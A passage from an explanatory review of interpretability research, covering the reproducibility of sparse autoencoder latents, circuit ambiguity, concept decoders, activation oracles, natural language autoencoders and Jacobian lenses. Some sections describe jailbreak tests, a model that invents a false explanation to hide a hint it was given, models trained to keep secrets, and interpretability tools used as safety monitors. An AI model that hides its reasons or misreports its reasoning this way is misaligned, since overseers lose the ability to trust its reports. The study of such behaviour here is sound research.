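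These results conflict less than they seem to. Even with an average of 0.80, a sizeable minority of latents could have no good match. Song and colleagues also used dictionaries half as large, worked on a different part of the network, and chose the settings that gave the highest agreement for each design. The two groups do disagree about TopK, which Song and colleagues found to be among the most consistent designs and Paulo and Belrose found to be less consistent than the older ReLU design.

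A much larger experiment supports Paulo and Belrose on that point. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a similar decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. In ReLU SAEs with about as many active latents, only 0.3% were unstable, but these SAEs explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the TopK SAEs. Selecting only for agreement between runs would therefore have favored the ReLU SAEs, which captured less of the activations.

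### Whether the unstable latents are noise

Removing the stable latents in GPT-2 damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues chose that ratio because unstable latents are active less often. The individual directions of the unstable latents changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space each time.

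When several features lie in a single plane, many different pairs of directions can describe every point in it, so training an SAE does little to favor one pair over another. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with 100 planted features in a 32-dimensional space. They placed 80 of the features in general positions and put the other 20 in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs.

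Because all 100 features were real, a latent's failure to reappear shows that the activations and the training objective weren't enough to determine a single answer, not that the SAE had found nothing real. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports a related pattern in networks trained to solve physics equations. Latents from different SAE seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.35, but causal tests still gave stable results about how concentrated the important computation was.

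Better training removes some of the instability. In GPT-2, the share of unstable latents fell as the SAEs trained on more tokens, then levelled off at about 8%, even with ten billion tokens. The encoder may cause some of the instability because it chooses the active latents in a single quick step. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaced that step with a separate search for the best latents for each activation. Agreement between dictionaries from different seeds was then 17.6% higher than the average for six SAE designs.

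### Similar scores from different latents

A refinement loop keeps the SAE with the best task scores, so it matters whether SAEs with similar scores have similar latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on between 5 million and 50 million tokens each with one trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data scored close to the 500-million-token version on reconstruction and single-latent probing. Several other scores rose and fell with no clear trend.

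The latents themselves took much longer to stabilize. After training on 5 million tokens, a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B shared 2% of its latents with the version trained on 500 million tokens, by the rule Paulo and Belrose used. The share rose to 17% after 25 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. According to an automated description, one latent in a moderately similar pair from another SAE design responded to medical words such as "cancer", while the other responded to mathematical expressions and code.

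These percentages would be easier to interpret alongside the agreement between two SAEs both trained on all 500 million tokens, which is unlikely to be anywhere near 100%. Even so, the dictionaries performed similarly on reconstruction and probing although most of their latents didn't match. Good scores on those tasks are therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the one correct set of features.

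### When there can be only one answer

Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which two perfect dictionaries must be identical. Song and colleagues adapt one such result. It assumes that every activation is exactly a sum of at most $k$ directions. It also requires that two different lists of latents, $f$ and $f'$, each with at most $k$ active, never produce the same activation. If $A$ is the matrix of directions, this means

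$$Af = Af' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f'$$

If two dictionaries of $m$ latents both meet this condition, and both reproduce a suitable set of examples exactly, then they are the same apart from the order and scale of their latents. The theorem guarantees that a suitable set exists with

$$k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

examples. With 16 features and 3 active at a time, that is 940,800. Song and colleagues got almost perfect recovery in a case of this size from only 50,000 examples, so the theorem asks for more than is necessary. For an SAE with 16,384 latents and 32 active at a time, the formula gives about $10^{200}$ examples. The theorem shows that a unique answer is possible in principle, but it can't explain the agreement that researchers see in practice.

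Real SAEs also leave some error, and nobody knows how many latents they should have. Song and colleagues planted 80 features and gave the SAE 160 latents. The learned directions matched the planted ones with an average similarity of 0.95, but separate runs matched each other at only 0.77, because several latents could reasonably match the same feature and each run kept different ones. With 80 latents for 800 features, the figures were 0.75 and 0.60. In both cases, the agreement between runs understated how closely each run matched the planted features. Low agreement between runs on a real model may also understate their accuracy, though we don't know by how much.

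### Changing the size of the dictionary

If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) of one size contained exactly the model's features, a larger one should have little to add. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for such a size. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They compared eight SAEs for GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, by moving latents from one SAE into another.

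When Leask and colleagues added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, some improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, which showed that its dictionary was incomplete. For example, the 1,536-latent SAE had a latent for the phrase "make sure", and the 768-latent SAE had nothing similar. Other latents made the reconstruction worse until the researchers removed similar latents from the smaller SAE, because the added latents duplicated information those already represented.

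To test whether latents were atomic, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. The second SAE broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into a sum of units for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E, among others. Given only the descriptions of such units, a language model picked the original latent out of five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. However, the sums accounted for only about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the latents weren't simply combinations of these units.

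Leask and colleagues blame the pressure for sparsity. Suppose a network has six features, three for colours and three for shapes. An SAE with six latents needs two active latents to represent a blue square, but an SAE with nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, needs only a single active latent. Training therefore favours the nine combinations over the network's six features. Leask and colleagues conclude that no size of SAE is canonical and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task.

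Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They assume that each activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed list, that the features' directions are distinct enough to recover which ones are present, and that the data include every combination of $K$ features in richly varying strengths. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can reproduce the activations exactly with fewer active latents. A dictionary with fewer directions in total would sometimes need at least twice as many active at once.

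The assumption about strengths rules out the nine combinations as a counterexample, even though they use one active latent where the true features need two. If $b$ is the direction for blue and $s$ the direction for square, a "blue square" latent pointing along $b + s$ works only when both are equally strong, so it can't represent $2b + s$, a strongly blue but less clearly square shape. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether the features in real models vary independently in strength, which neither group measured directly.

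Peng and colleagues also prove that an SAE too small to hold every feature should still find the most common ones, provided it comes close to the lowest achievable error and has the right number of active latents. The guarantee is weak, because if the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, quadrupling the dictionary only doubles the number of guaranteed features. But it leads to testable predictions, which they checked on two models that turn a whole text into one vector. In SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of directions for one model and 69% for the other had matches in all five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072 latents.

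They also looked at latents for first letters. As the dictionary grew, the latent for words beginning with "a" got worse at detecting those words and then recovered, as their theory predicts for a concept that splits and comes back. The dip disappeared when they gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest. Leask and colleagues had kept about 40 latents active while making their dictionaries 128 times larger, which may have produced some of the combinations they found.

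This is good evidence that feature splitting is partly avoidable. It is weaker evidence that the features are atomic, since a mixture of two concepts could also persist at every dictionary size if the two often occurred together. The result may also not extend to all parts of a network. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) studied a model of molecules and found that, at the first layer, over 80% of a dictionary's latents had near-copies in a dictionary twice as large, but only 55 to 65% did in deeper layers.

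### Changing the design

Different SAE designs rest on different assumptions about how a model arranges its concepts. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives these assumptions from the encoder, which determines the region of activation space where each latent can be active.

In the ReLU and JumpReLU designs, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. Hindupur and colleagues made two-dimensional data in which each concept was a cluster of points. A straight line could easily separate the clusters far from the centre from the rest, but not those nearer the centre. The best latents in both designs reached an F1 score of 1 for an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 for an inner one.

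TopK instead assumes that all concepts need the same number of dimensions, because it activates the same number of latents for every input. Hindupur and colleagues tested it on five concepts that needed between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of the variation in a concept only when it had more active latents than the concept had dimensions, so any fixed number of latents fell short of 80% for some concepts or was more than others needed.

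Hindupur and colleagues then built SpaDE, a new design in which a latent's activity depends on how close the activation is to a stored point. SpaDE recovered both kinds of cluster, but it relies on its own assumption, that distance separates concepts. They don't present it as the best SAE for every purpose. Their artificial data contained only one concept at a time, whereas a language model's activation usually combines many.

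Two designs can agree because they share a limitation. In the cluster example, ReLU and JumpReLU would both find the outer cluster and miss the inner one. Someone who knew only that they agreed might conclude that the inner cluster wasn't there.

A more common assumption is that each concept is a direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts this assumption with methods that represent a concept by a set of points along its shape. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. An SAE can cover the plane of the circle with a few directions, but different runs may produce different directions, and none of them has to correspond to a day.

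### Many explanations of one network

Researchers who study circuits face the same problem. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines a network small enough to check exhaustively. It has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether only the first input is true or only the second is.

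Méloux and colleagues tested the possible subnetworks by deleting everything else each time, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each subnetwork's neurons as logic gates that fitted all the activations, and found 45,543 in total, an average of 535.8 per subnetwork. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each could be running. They found 159 placements that passed every intervention test, including some for each algorithm.

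The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

These counts prove that the tests can't pick out a single explanation, even with complete access to the network. The network isn't necessarily running thousands of algorithms at once, because a subnetwork may give the right answers when everything else is removed and yet contribute little to the output of the intact network. Méloux and colleagues discuss a stricter test, which would require an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. They also describe the pragmatist's reply that several explanations can be acceptable at once.

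Large models may be less ambiguous. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. But the decline stopped at about four gates, and language models may have plenty of spare capacity.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that a complicated enough translation between a network and an algorithm can fit any algorithm to any network, provided, roughly, that each layer's activations still distinguish every input and can lead to every possible output. The translation can then work like a lookup table, identifying the input from the activations and assigning the values the algorithm would have had. In that case, the translation does the computation that people attribute to the network.

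The same thing happened in practice, on the task of completing a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. Flexible translations made untrained language models with random weights match the algorithm's predictions in 100% of intervention tests, even though those models couldn't do the task.

Limiting translations to linear ones avoids this result, but then a causal test depends on the same assumption about directions as an SAE, so if both succeed, the two results are less independent than they look. As the language models trained, simpler translations were enough for a perfect score, which suggests a better approach. Researchers could report the simplest translation that still fits and compare it with the simplest one that fits a random network, although *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* finds no principled way to trade simplicity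 against accuracy.

### Structure that belongs to the data

Even if every SAE found the same latents, those latents might describe the input texts rather than the model. Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues made this argument in 2025. A model's activations contain patterns from its input, whether or not later layers use them. A method that looks only for patterns in activations can't identify which ones later layers use.

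Suppose that most of the French texts in a dataset are recipes, and that the model handles language and topic separately. An SAE may still learn a single latent for French recipes, because it is trained to keep few latents active and one can replace two. Runs with different seeds could all learn that latent because they train on the same lopsided dataset.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from a GPT-2 with random weights, which still received ordinary text. The share of stable latents fell sharply, even though many latents had plausible explanations. So patterns in the text are not enough by themselves to make latents reproducible, and in this test stability distinguished the trained model from the random one better than the explanation score did.

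But the control doesn't fully answer Bushnaq's argument, because a trained network organises information that a random network would scramble. It may keep some of that information organised even though no later step uses it, either because an earlier layer already used it or because it accompanies something the network needs. SAEs could find this unused information reliably in every run.

Training SAEs on different texts is a better check on accidents like the French recipes. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs trained on five selections from their data, including one with only Wikipedia-based datasets and one without any. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, depending on the pair. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, at most 15% matched, and usually almost none did. The directions shared between SAEs are therefore unlikely to be quirks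 of one dataset. They could still reflect patterns common to nearly all text, and only an intervention can show whether the model uses those patterns.

### Agreement between separately trained models

The Platonic representation hypothesis is the conjecture that capable models end up with similar representations because they all learn about the same world. If it is right, a concept that many models share is a good candidate for a real feature of each. Ghosh and colleagues summarise earlier work by Lan and colleagues as showing that the spaces SAE latents span are similar even across different language models. This is compatible with the seed experiments, in which the whole region was also more reproducible than the individual directions inside it.

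Two models with similar representations may still use them in different computations. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two models perform a task by the same process without first describing that process. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

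To approximate this, they make variants of each model by altering parts that play no role in the task. They then test whether a model's representations are closer to those of its own variant or the other model. Representations count as closer if a linear transformation turns one into the other more accurately. If the two models work the same way, the variant and the other model should each be closer about half the time. The score is 1 in that case and 0 if a model is always closer to its own variant.

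Sun and Toneva checked the method on networks they built to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their algorithms sorted the list first and two counted duplicates. Pairs of different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while a sorting algorithm paired with a counting one scored 0.01. The method therefore detected similarity between related algorithms as well as exact equivalence.

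Sun and Toneva then tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on completing a sentence with the right name. Average similarity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, even though the Pythia models ranged from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights. Between the families, it was 0.13. This fits earlier circuit studies, which found that the two families solve the task differently. However, a couple of pairs from different families were unexpectedly similar, and Sun and Toneva couldn't explain why.

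These results count against a simple form of convergence, because two families of models learned different processes for the same task. The high scores within a family are weak evidence of independent agreement, since its members have similar designs and training data. The method also requires an already identified circuit, so an error in identifying it would carry over into the comparison. The method is more useful for extending an explanation from a small model to a larger one in the same family than for showing that the explanation is correct.

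### What would make agreement strong evidence

The strength of the evidence from a match depends mainly on how often the two tools would agree on something false. Suppose a latent has a 50% chance of being a real feature, and a second tool would find a real feature 90% of the time. If the second tool is so similar to the first that it would also reproduce a false feature 60% of the time, a match raises the chance only to 60%. If it would reproduce a false feature just 5% of the time, a match raises the chance to about 95%. Rerunning the first tool with ten new seeds doesn't help if the same bias affects all ten runs.

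Tools can share a bias that nobody has noticed. Balagansky and colleagues found good matches between latents in neighbouring layers of Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models, using the company's own SAEs. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the team that all the SAEs in that collection had started from the same random seed, and they think the good matches probably depended on the shared seed.

Researchers can also produce agreement deliberately. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many SAEs, kept the ones that reappeared most often and used them to initialize a new SAE. The new SAE was more stable and reconstructed the activations about as well as before. This may be a sensible way to build a dictionary, but its stability is no longer independent evidence that its latents are the model's real concepts, because the researchers chose those latents for reappearing across SAEs. If the refinement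 loop rewarded agreement between seeds, Goodhart's law would apply to that score too.

Agreement between methods would be stronger evidence if the methods had little in common. They should use different texts, so that an accidental combination in one dataset doesn't appear in the other. They should also have different objectives. For example, one could be an SAE, which looks for short sums, and the other a method that looks for variables that predict the effects of interventions. It would also help if one method used the model's weights and the other its activations, since patterns that exist only in the input should have less influence on a method that starts from the weights.

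Researchers would then have to test the methods' findings on a prediction that none of the methods had used. For example, two methods might both report separate colour and shape features in the network with colours and shapes. Researchers could take an activation for a red triangle, subtract the red direction and add the blue one. If the model uses colour and shape separately, it should answer questions as it does for a blue triangle, including questions that weren't used to find the directions. If it has a separate variable for every combination, the edit will probably fail on at least some of those questions. Even if a nine-latent SAE reappeared with every seed and scored well on every colour and shape task, this experiment could still show that the model doesn't represent colours and shapes the way the SAE does.

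## When the interpreter itself is trained on the task

Researchers train an SAE to reconstruct activations and find out afterwards whether its latents are useful. They can also train the interpreting tool on the useful task itself, which makes the refinement loop part of training. If useful tasks lead to a model's concepts, this should be the fastest way to reach them, but it also makes Goodhart's law a greater risk.

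### Predicting what a model will say

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built a two-part tool of this kind. An encoder takes an activation from the model under study and reduces it to a short list of active concepts. A decoder then uses only that list to answer a question about the model's behaviour. Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, its list has to be useful for many different questions.

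For an activation $a$, the encoder calculates

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$W_{\text{enc}}$ holds a direction for each of 32,768 possible concepts. TopK keeps the 16 most active and sets the rest to zero, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns the result into a vector the decoder can take as input. This is almost the same as an SAE's encoder, but the training objective is different.

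Each training example is a passage of web text, cut into three consecutive pieces of 16 tokens. The model under study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reads the first two pieces, and the encoder compresses its activations on the second. The decoder is a copy of Llama with a small trainable addition. It receives the concepts, but not the text of the first two pieces, and has to predict the third piece one token at a time. If $s_t$ is the $t$-th token of that piece, the loss is

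$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{16} \log p(s_t \mid s_1,\dots,s_{t-1},\ \text{concepts})$$

If the concepts raise the probability of the right token from 1/4 to 1/2, the loss on that token falls from 1.39 to 0.69. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together. Huang and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama had assumed about a user, such as whether the user was married.

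The researchers tested the decoder on things that Llama doesn't report about itself. One test used jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give instructions it would normally refuse to give. When the prompt disguised the request as a lesson in a dream, the decoder identified the harmful action 50% of the time, while every other method, including asking Llama, stayed below 30%. In another test, the researchers gave Llama the answer to a question about a large prime number and called it a "top-secret shortcut". When asked about shortcuts afterwards, Llama tended to make up a clever method of calculation. The decoder was better at revealing the hint, but it did best when the researchers bypassed the concept list and gave it the raw activations. Bypassing the list also more than tripled the decoder's success on one of the jailbreaks, so the list was leaving out useful information.

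### Whether competence implies understanding

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the tool's developers, makes the general case in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*. He thinks that DeepMind's pragmatists pay too little attention to how networks build computations out of parts, and that Gao's goal of full understanding is very indirect and may be impossible. He proposes instead to choose a task that an AI assistant couldn't do well without learning something important about a network's internal structure, so that, in the words of the paper on concept decoders, "its competence implies understanding". Examples include predicting the results of interventions and finding the neurons that turn a behaviour on or off. Researchers would train the assistant on as much data as possible, and design it so that people can extract what it has learned. He expects a large enough assistant, trained on enough data,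 to understand the network completely.

Steinhardt doesn't claim that the listed concepts are the model's own. He values sparse lists because people can inspect them, not because they undo superposition. So if training produces a complete understanding, it would be in the weights of the assistant, another neural network that nobody can read, and people would get only the part that passes through the list.

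The argument also needs a task with no shortcut, and predicting behaviour from activations has one. The decoder is a copy of Llama. If it could recover the original text from the activations, it could predict what Llama will do by processing the same text in the same way, without learning anything about how Llama represents it. Researchers call this text inversion. The concept list is too roomy to prevent it. The number of ways to choose 16 concepts from 32,768 is

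$$\binom{32768}{16} \approx 2^{196}$$

so the choice can carry up to 196 bits for each token, while it takes only about 17 bits to say which of the 128,000 or so tokens in Llama's vocabulary it was. A simple encoder can't use all of that capacity, but it doesn't have to.

The jailbreak and hint tests can't rule out text inversion, because the harmful action and the hint are both in the prompt. One of the decoder's answers repeats the phrase "top-secret shortcut". That answer is correct and would be useful to a safety team, but the decoder may have got it from the prompt's words rather than from anything Llama did with them. The main training task has a similar weakness. The decoder was trained to predict the web page's actual next words, so training rewarded any concept that helped, whether or not Llama used it. Huang and colleagues also tried training the decoder to match Llama's own predictions,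 which worked slightly less well.

Another of their tests is much better evidence, because the text gives no clue to the right answer and the researchers know what it is. They sent Llama the message "Hi." and added a direction for a concept such as oceans to its activations, then asked the decoder whether Llama was thinking about anything specific. Although the decoder had never trained on altered activations, it named a directly relevant concept much more often than Llama did. But when the researchers compared the dictionaries directly by listing the 16 concepts closest to the added direction, an ordinary SAE supplied more relevant ones. They conclude that standard SAEs may still be the best dictionaries for studying Llama.

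Better predictions didn't reliably bring better concepts during training either. The decoder's predictions kept improving, but in a run of 72 million tokens nearly a third of the concepts stopped activating, and the dictionary got worse at capturing facts about users. An extra term in the loss largely fixed this. Even with that term, the concepts stopped getting easier to explain somewhere between 72 and 144 million tokens, and SAEs with 50 active latents overtook them.

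### A list that only the decoder can read

Since training rewards the list for helping the decoder, the list can end up encoding information in a way that the decoder can use but people struggle to interpret. In one example, hidden instructions implied that the user was male, and the decoder had to identify which gender Llama was assuming. Two of the relevant concepts had descriptions about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A decoder can easily learn to associate these names with male users, but a person reading the list would probably not know why they were there.

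Steinhardt suggests optimising the list for a human reader, with another language model standing in for the human during training. He also suggests asking the assistant for claims that people can test. The second idea seems safer, because an easy-to-read list can still be wrong.

The decoder's explanation of why Llama refuses harmful requests shows how hard such claims are to check. Llama usually says it is protecting the user. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, about half of the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability. A concept about legal contexts and responsibility was also among the most active for 48 of the 50 requests. They count this as independent support because a separate procedure wrote the concept's description, but the decoder based its answer on that same list of concepts. The description also covers full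 stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active on many harmless requests too.

Their claim about arithmetic had firmer support. When comparing 9.11 and 9.9, Llama often gives 9.11 as the larger number. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of its answers about such comparisons, and date concepts were active in over 90% of cases. Earlier researchers had found date-related neurons and shown that suppressing them corrected the mistake. That experiment changed the model and didn't depend on the decoder or its list.

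### Putting activations into words

Other researchers have done without the list and trained a language model to describe activations directly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of several models to answer questions about the original's activations. A prompt to the oracle contains placeholder tokens followed by a question. At each placeholder, they add an activation $v$ from the original model to the oracle's own activation $h$:

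$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The scaling gives every added activation a suitable size, so the oracle receives the activation's direction but not its original length. The oracles trained on about a million examples of three kinds: answering questions about hidden instructions the model had received (to talk like a pirate, for instance), answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words that came before or after the activations.

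Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models with secrets. In one game, models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. The oracles did at least as well as every such method on all four auditing tasks, and at least as well as the best method of any kind on three.

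Text inversion is a serious concern because one of the training tasks is to recover nearby text. To control for it, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, gave a model only the words "My name is" followed by a name, and asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favourite food. The oracle had trained on activations from the original model, which had never encountered these people, so neither the text nor the oracle's own knowledge could supply the answer. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time, so they were evidently getting some information from the activations. The low scores may partly reflect the models under study, which answered direct questions about these facts correctly over 80% of the time but did little better than chance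 on yes-or-no versions of the same questions.

The oracles are often wrong, and they usually answer even when they have little evidence. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) criticizes two of the three training tasks, the questions about hidden instructions and the prediction of nearby text. It proposes better training conversations, activations from several layers at once and a stronger injection, among other changes, but describes these as partial remedies. It says the largest gains will probably come from a better version of the task that needs no labels.

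Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, need no questions or answers for their main training. One language model, the verbaliser $V$, turns an activation into a written description. A second, the reconstructor $R$, has to rebuild the activation from the description alone:

$$a \;\xrightarrow{\;V\;}\; \text{text} \;\xrightarrow{\;R\;}\; \hat{a}$$

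The verbaliser and reconstructor are trained together by reinforcement learning, which rewards them when the reconstruction $\hat{a}$ is close to the original activation $a$. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the descriptions can't be graded directly because nobody knows what an activation encodes. The method therefore uses an SAE's objective, with a passage of English in place of the latents, and has the same weakness. If the verbaliser wrote "harbour" whenever an activation concerned debt, and the reconstructor learned the same rule, the reconstruction could be perfect even though the description was wrong. Both parts start out as language models, which should keep the meanings of their words close to ordinary English, but also means that the text will sound plausible whether or not it is right.

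The descriptions have still been useful. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with these autoencoders did better than agents without them, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. The descriptions also helped Anthropic's researchers find the training data that made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answer English questions in other languages. The researchers could then check that data directly.

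### Text that nobody can trace

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh uses these autoencoders as an example of what goes wrong when researchers judge understanding by usefulness. The autoencoder paper acknowledges that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the verbaliser might infer things the activation doesn't contain. A report that a model is reasoning about being tested could therefore be the verbaliser's own guess. In yogesh's view, the method may then fail both as a way to understand models and as a safety monitor, and activation oracles raise a similar concern.

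This seems right about any single explanation, but researchers can still measure how often explanations are wrong. The experiments with the added ocean direction and the fictional people do this for related tools, because the experimenters know the answer and the text doesn't contain it. If a trained interpreter failed such tests, there would be no grounds for saying it reads the model.

The reconstructor makes further checks possible. Researchers could delete one sentence of a description and see how much worse the rebuilt activation gets. If the reconstruction hardly changes, the sentence was probably padding or a guess. They could also paraphrase the description. If the reconstruction then fails, the two models were relying on the wording rather than the meaning. For a causal check, they could change "the user is a doctor" to "the user is a nurse", rebuild both activations and add the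 difference to the running model, which should then treat the user as a nurse. None of these checks traces a phrase to its source as exactly as a list of 16 concepts does, and a false phrase could still pass them if it usually accompanies a true one.

### From the J-lens to the J++ lens

Another tool recently went through this refinement loop over a few months. A language model's last step turns its final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens, an older tool, applies that step to an activation from an earlier layer to get a list of words from the middle of the computation. It assumes that all layers use the same coordinates, and its output is mostly unreadable in early layers.

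Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced that assumption with a measurement. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates how a small change in an activation $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, affects the model's final activations at that token and all later ones. It averages the effect over tokens and a thousand texts:

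$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Suppose a small push in some direction raises the score for "Mars" by three units per unit of push in one text and lowers it by one in another. The average effect over the two texts is a rise of one unit per unit of push. Averaging separates what a direction generally makes the model more likely to say from its effect in one text. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$, apply the model's usual last step and look at the words with the highest scores.

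Nobody rewards this lens for plausible prose, and anyone can calculate how much each part of an activation adds to a word's score, apart from a final rescaling. Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the representations that the lens picks out. When they suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at more complex reasoning. They then predicted that training a model on what it would say if interrupted would also change its behaviour when nobody interrupts. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in uninterrupted use, and removing the new representations largely undid the improvement. This result supports the lens more strongly than any collection of apt words, because the prediction could easily have failed.

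Others have had mixed results replicating the work. Nanda's commentary, one of those Anthropic published on the work, independently replicates some of the findings on an open model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes an unsuccessful attempt on a much older and smaller model.

In roughly the first third of a model's layers, the J-lens gives mostly noise. Either those layers contain nothing that the model could put into words, or they do and the lens misses it. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* argues for the second explanation. The J-lens works backwards from the last layer, so errors can build up on the way to the first. The R-lens changes that backward calculation without changing the model. For example, many layers multiply two numbers. If the numbers are 3 and 2, the output is 6, but multiplying each number by its derivative credits each with 6, for a total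 of 12. The R-lens halves each credit, so the total is 6 again. It also treats the factor that rescales an activation as a constant.

The R-lens's developers compared it with the J-lens on prompts with an expected intermediate word. For "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", that word is "Mars". Other prompts contained a misspelling, the first line of a rhyming couplet, a question in another language or a description of an unnamed concept such as fame. They scored each lens by how often the expected word appeared in its top ten. The R-lens did better on every model except the smallest in each of the two architectures they tried, and its advantage grew with model size. In a question about the capital of the country sushi comes from, "Japan" appeared on the word "sushi" at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the J-lens.

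People supplied these answers by working out how they would solve the problem. A model might have learned that the fourth planet is red without going through Mars. So for 30 of the two-step questions, the developers removed the direction for the expected word and checked whether the model still answered correctly. On nearly all the models, accuracy fell further when they removed the R-lens's direction than when they removed the J-lens's. This is good evidence that the R-lens's directions matter more to the answer. The developers also trained probes to estimate how early a concept could appear, but for landmarks the R-lens found concepts before the probes did, so the probes didn't show the earliest possible point.

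The J++ lens, which Anthropic described in October 2026, addresses another source of noise. Some token positions have very erratic derivatives, which distort an average that counts every position equally. The new lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, fits a separate $J_\ell$ to each cluster and combines these matrices with learned weights, which mostly discard the noisy clusters. It keeps the R-lens's rules and filters out spurious words at the end. Across Anthropic's evaluations, it found the intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

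The filter and the learned weights make the lens more useful but also bring back some of the dangers of a trained interpreter, because somebody has to decide which words are spurious. The R-lens's developers counted a Chinese word for "locking" as trash because it seemed unrelated to the prompt, and accepted a Chinese word for "of color" because it matched. That rule is sensible for detecting the concept of Mars when a model processes a question about planets. But if a model grouped things in a way people don't, the words nearest to that concept would probably look like trash too, and a loop that rewards clean output would remove them.

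### What convergence would look like

If the lenses were converging, each new version should change the readings less than the one before. The R-lens differed from the J-lens most in the early layers, where the J-lens was known to be failing. This is encouraging because a correction should have the largest effect where the old instrument was worst. The next step would be to compare the top ten words from the R-lens and the J++ lens, layer by layer, on texts not used to build either. Agreement would still be weak evidence, because the J++ lens includes the R-lens's rules and both start from the same average.

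For now, the number of tools is growing. In late November 2026, *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) presented a family tree of lenses and pointed readers to a table for choosing one to suit their project. The lenses also have a benchmark, WorkspaceBench, which gives the refinement loop a score to improve. Researchers are using the lenses in other work too. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to read what single neurons add to a model's output, and any bias in the lens could carry over into their results.

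A better test would make a wrong intermediate word lead to a wrong prediction. Gurnee and colleagues describe how to swap two words' directions within an activation. If Mars is a step in the planet question, swapping it for Neptune should change the answer from red to blue, and the same swap should change answers about moons or distance from the Sun. Merely damaging the model wouldn't produce the right answers for Neptune. Researchers could count how often such swaps work for each successive lens, on questions that played no part in its design, and see whether the count levels off.

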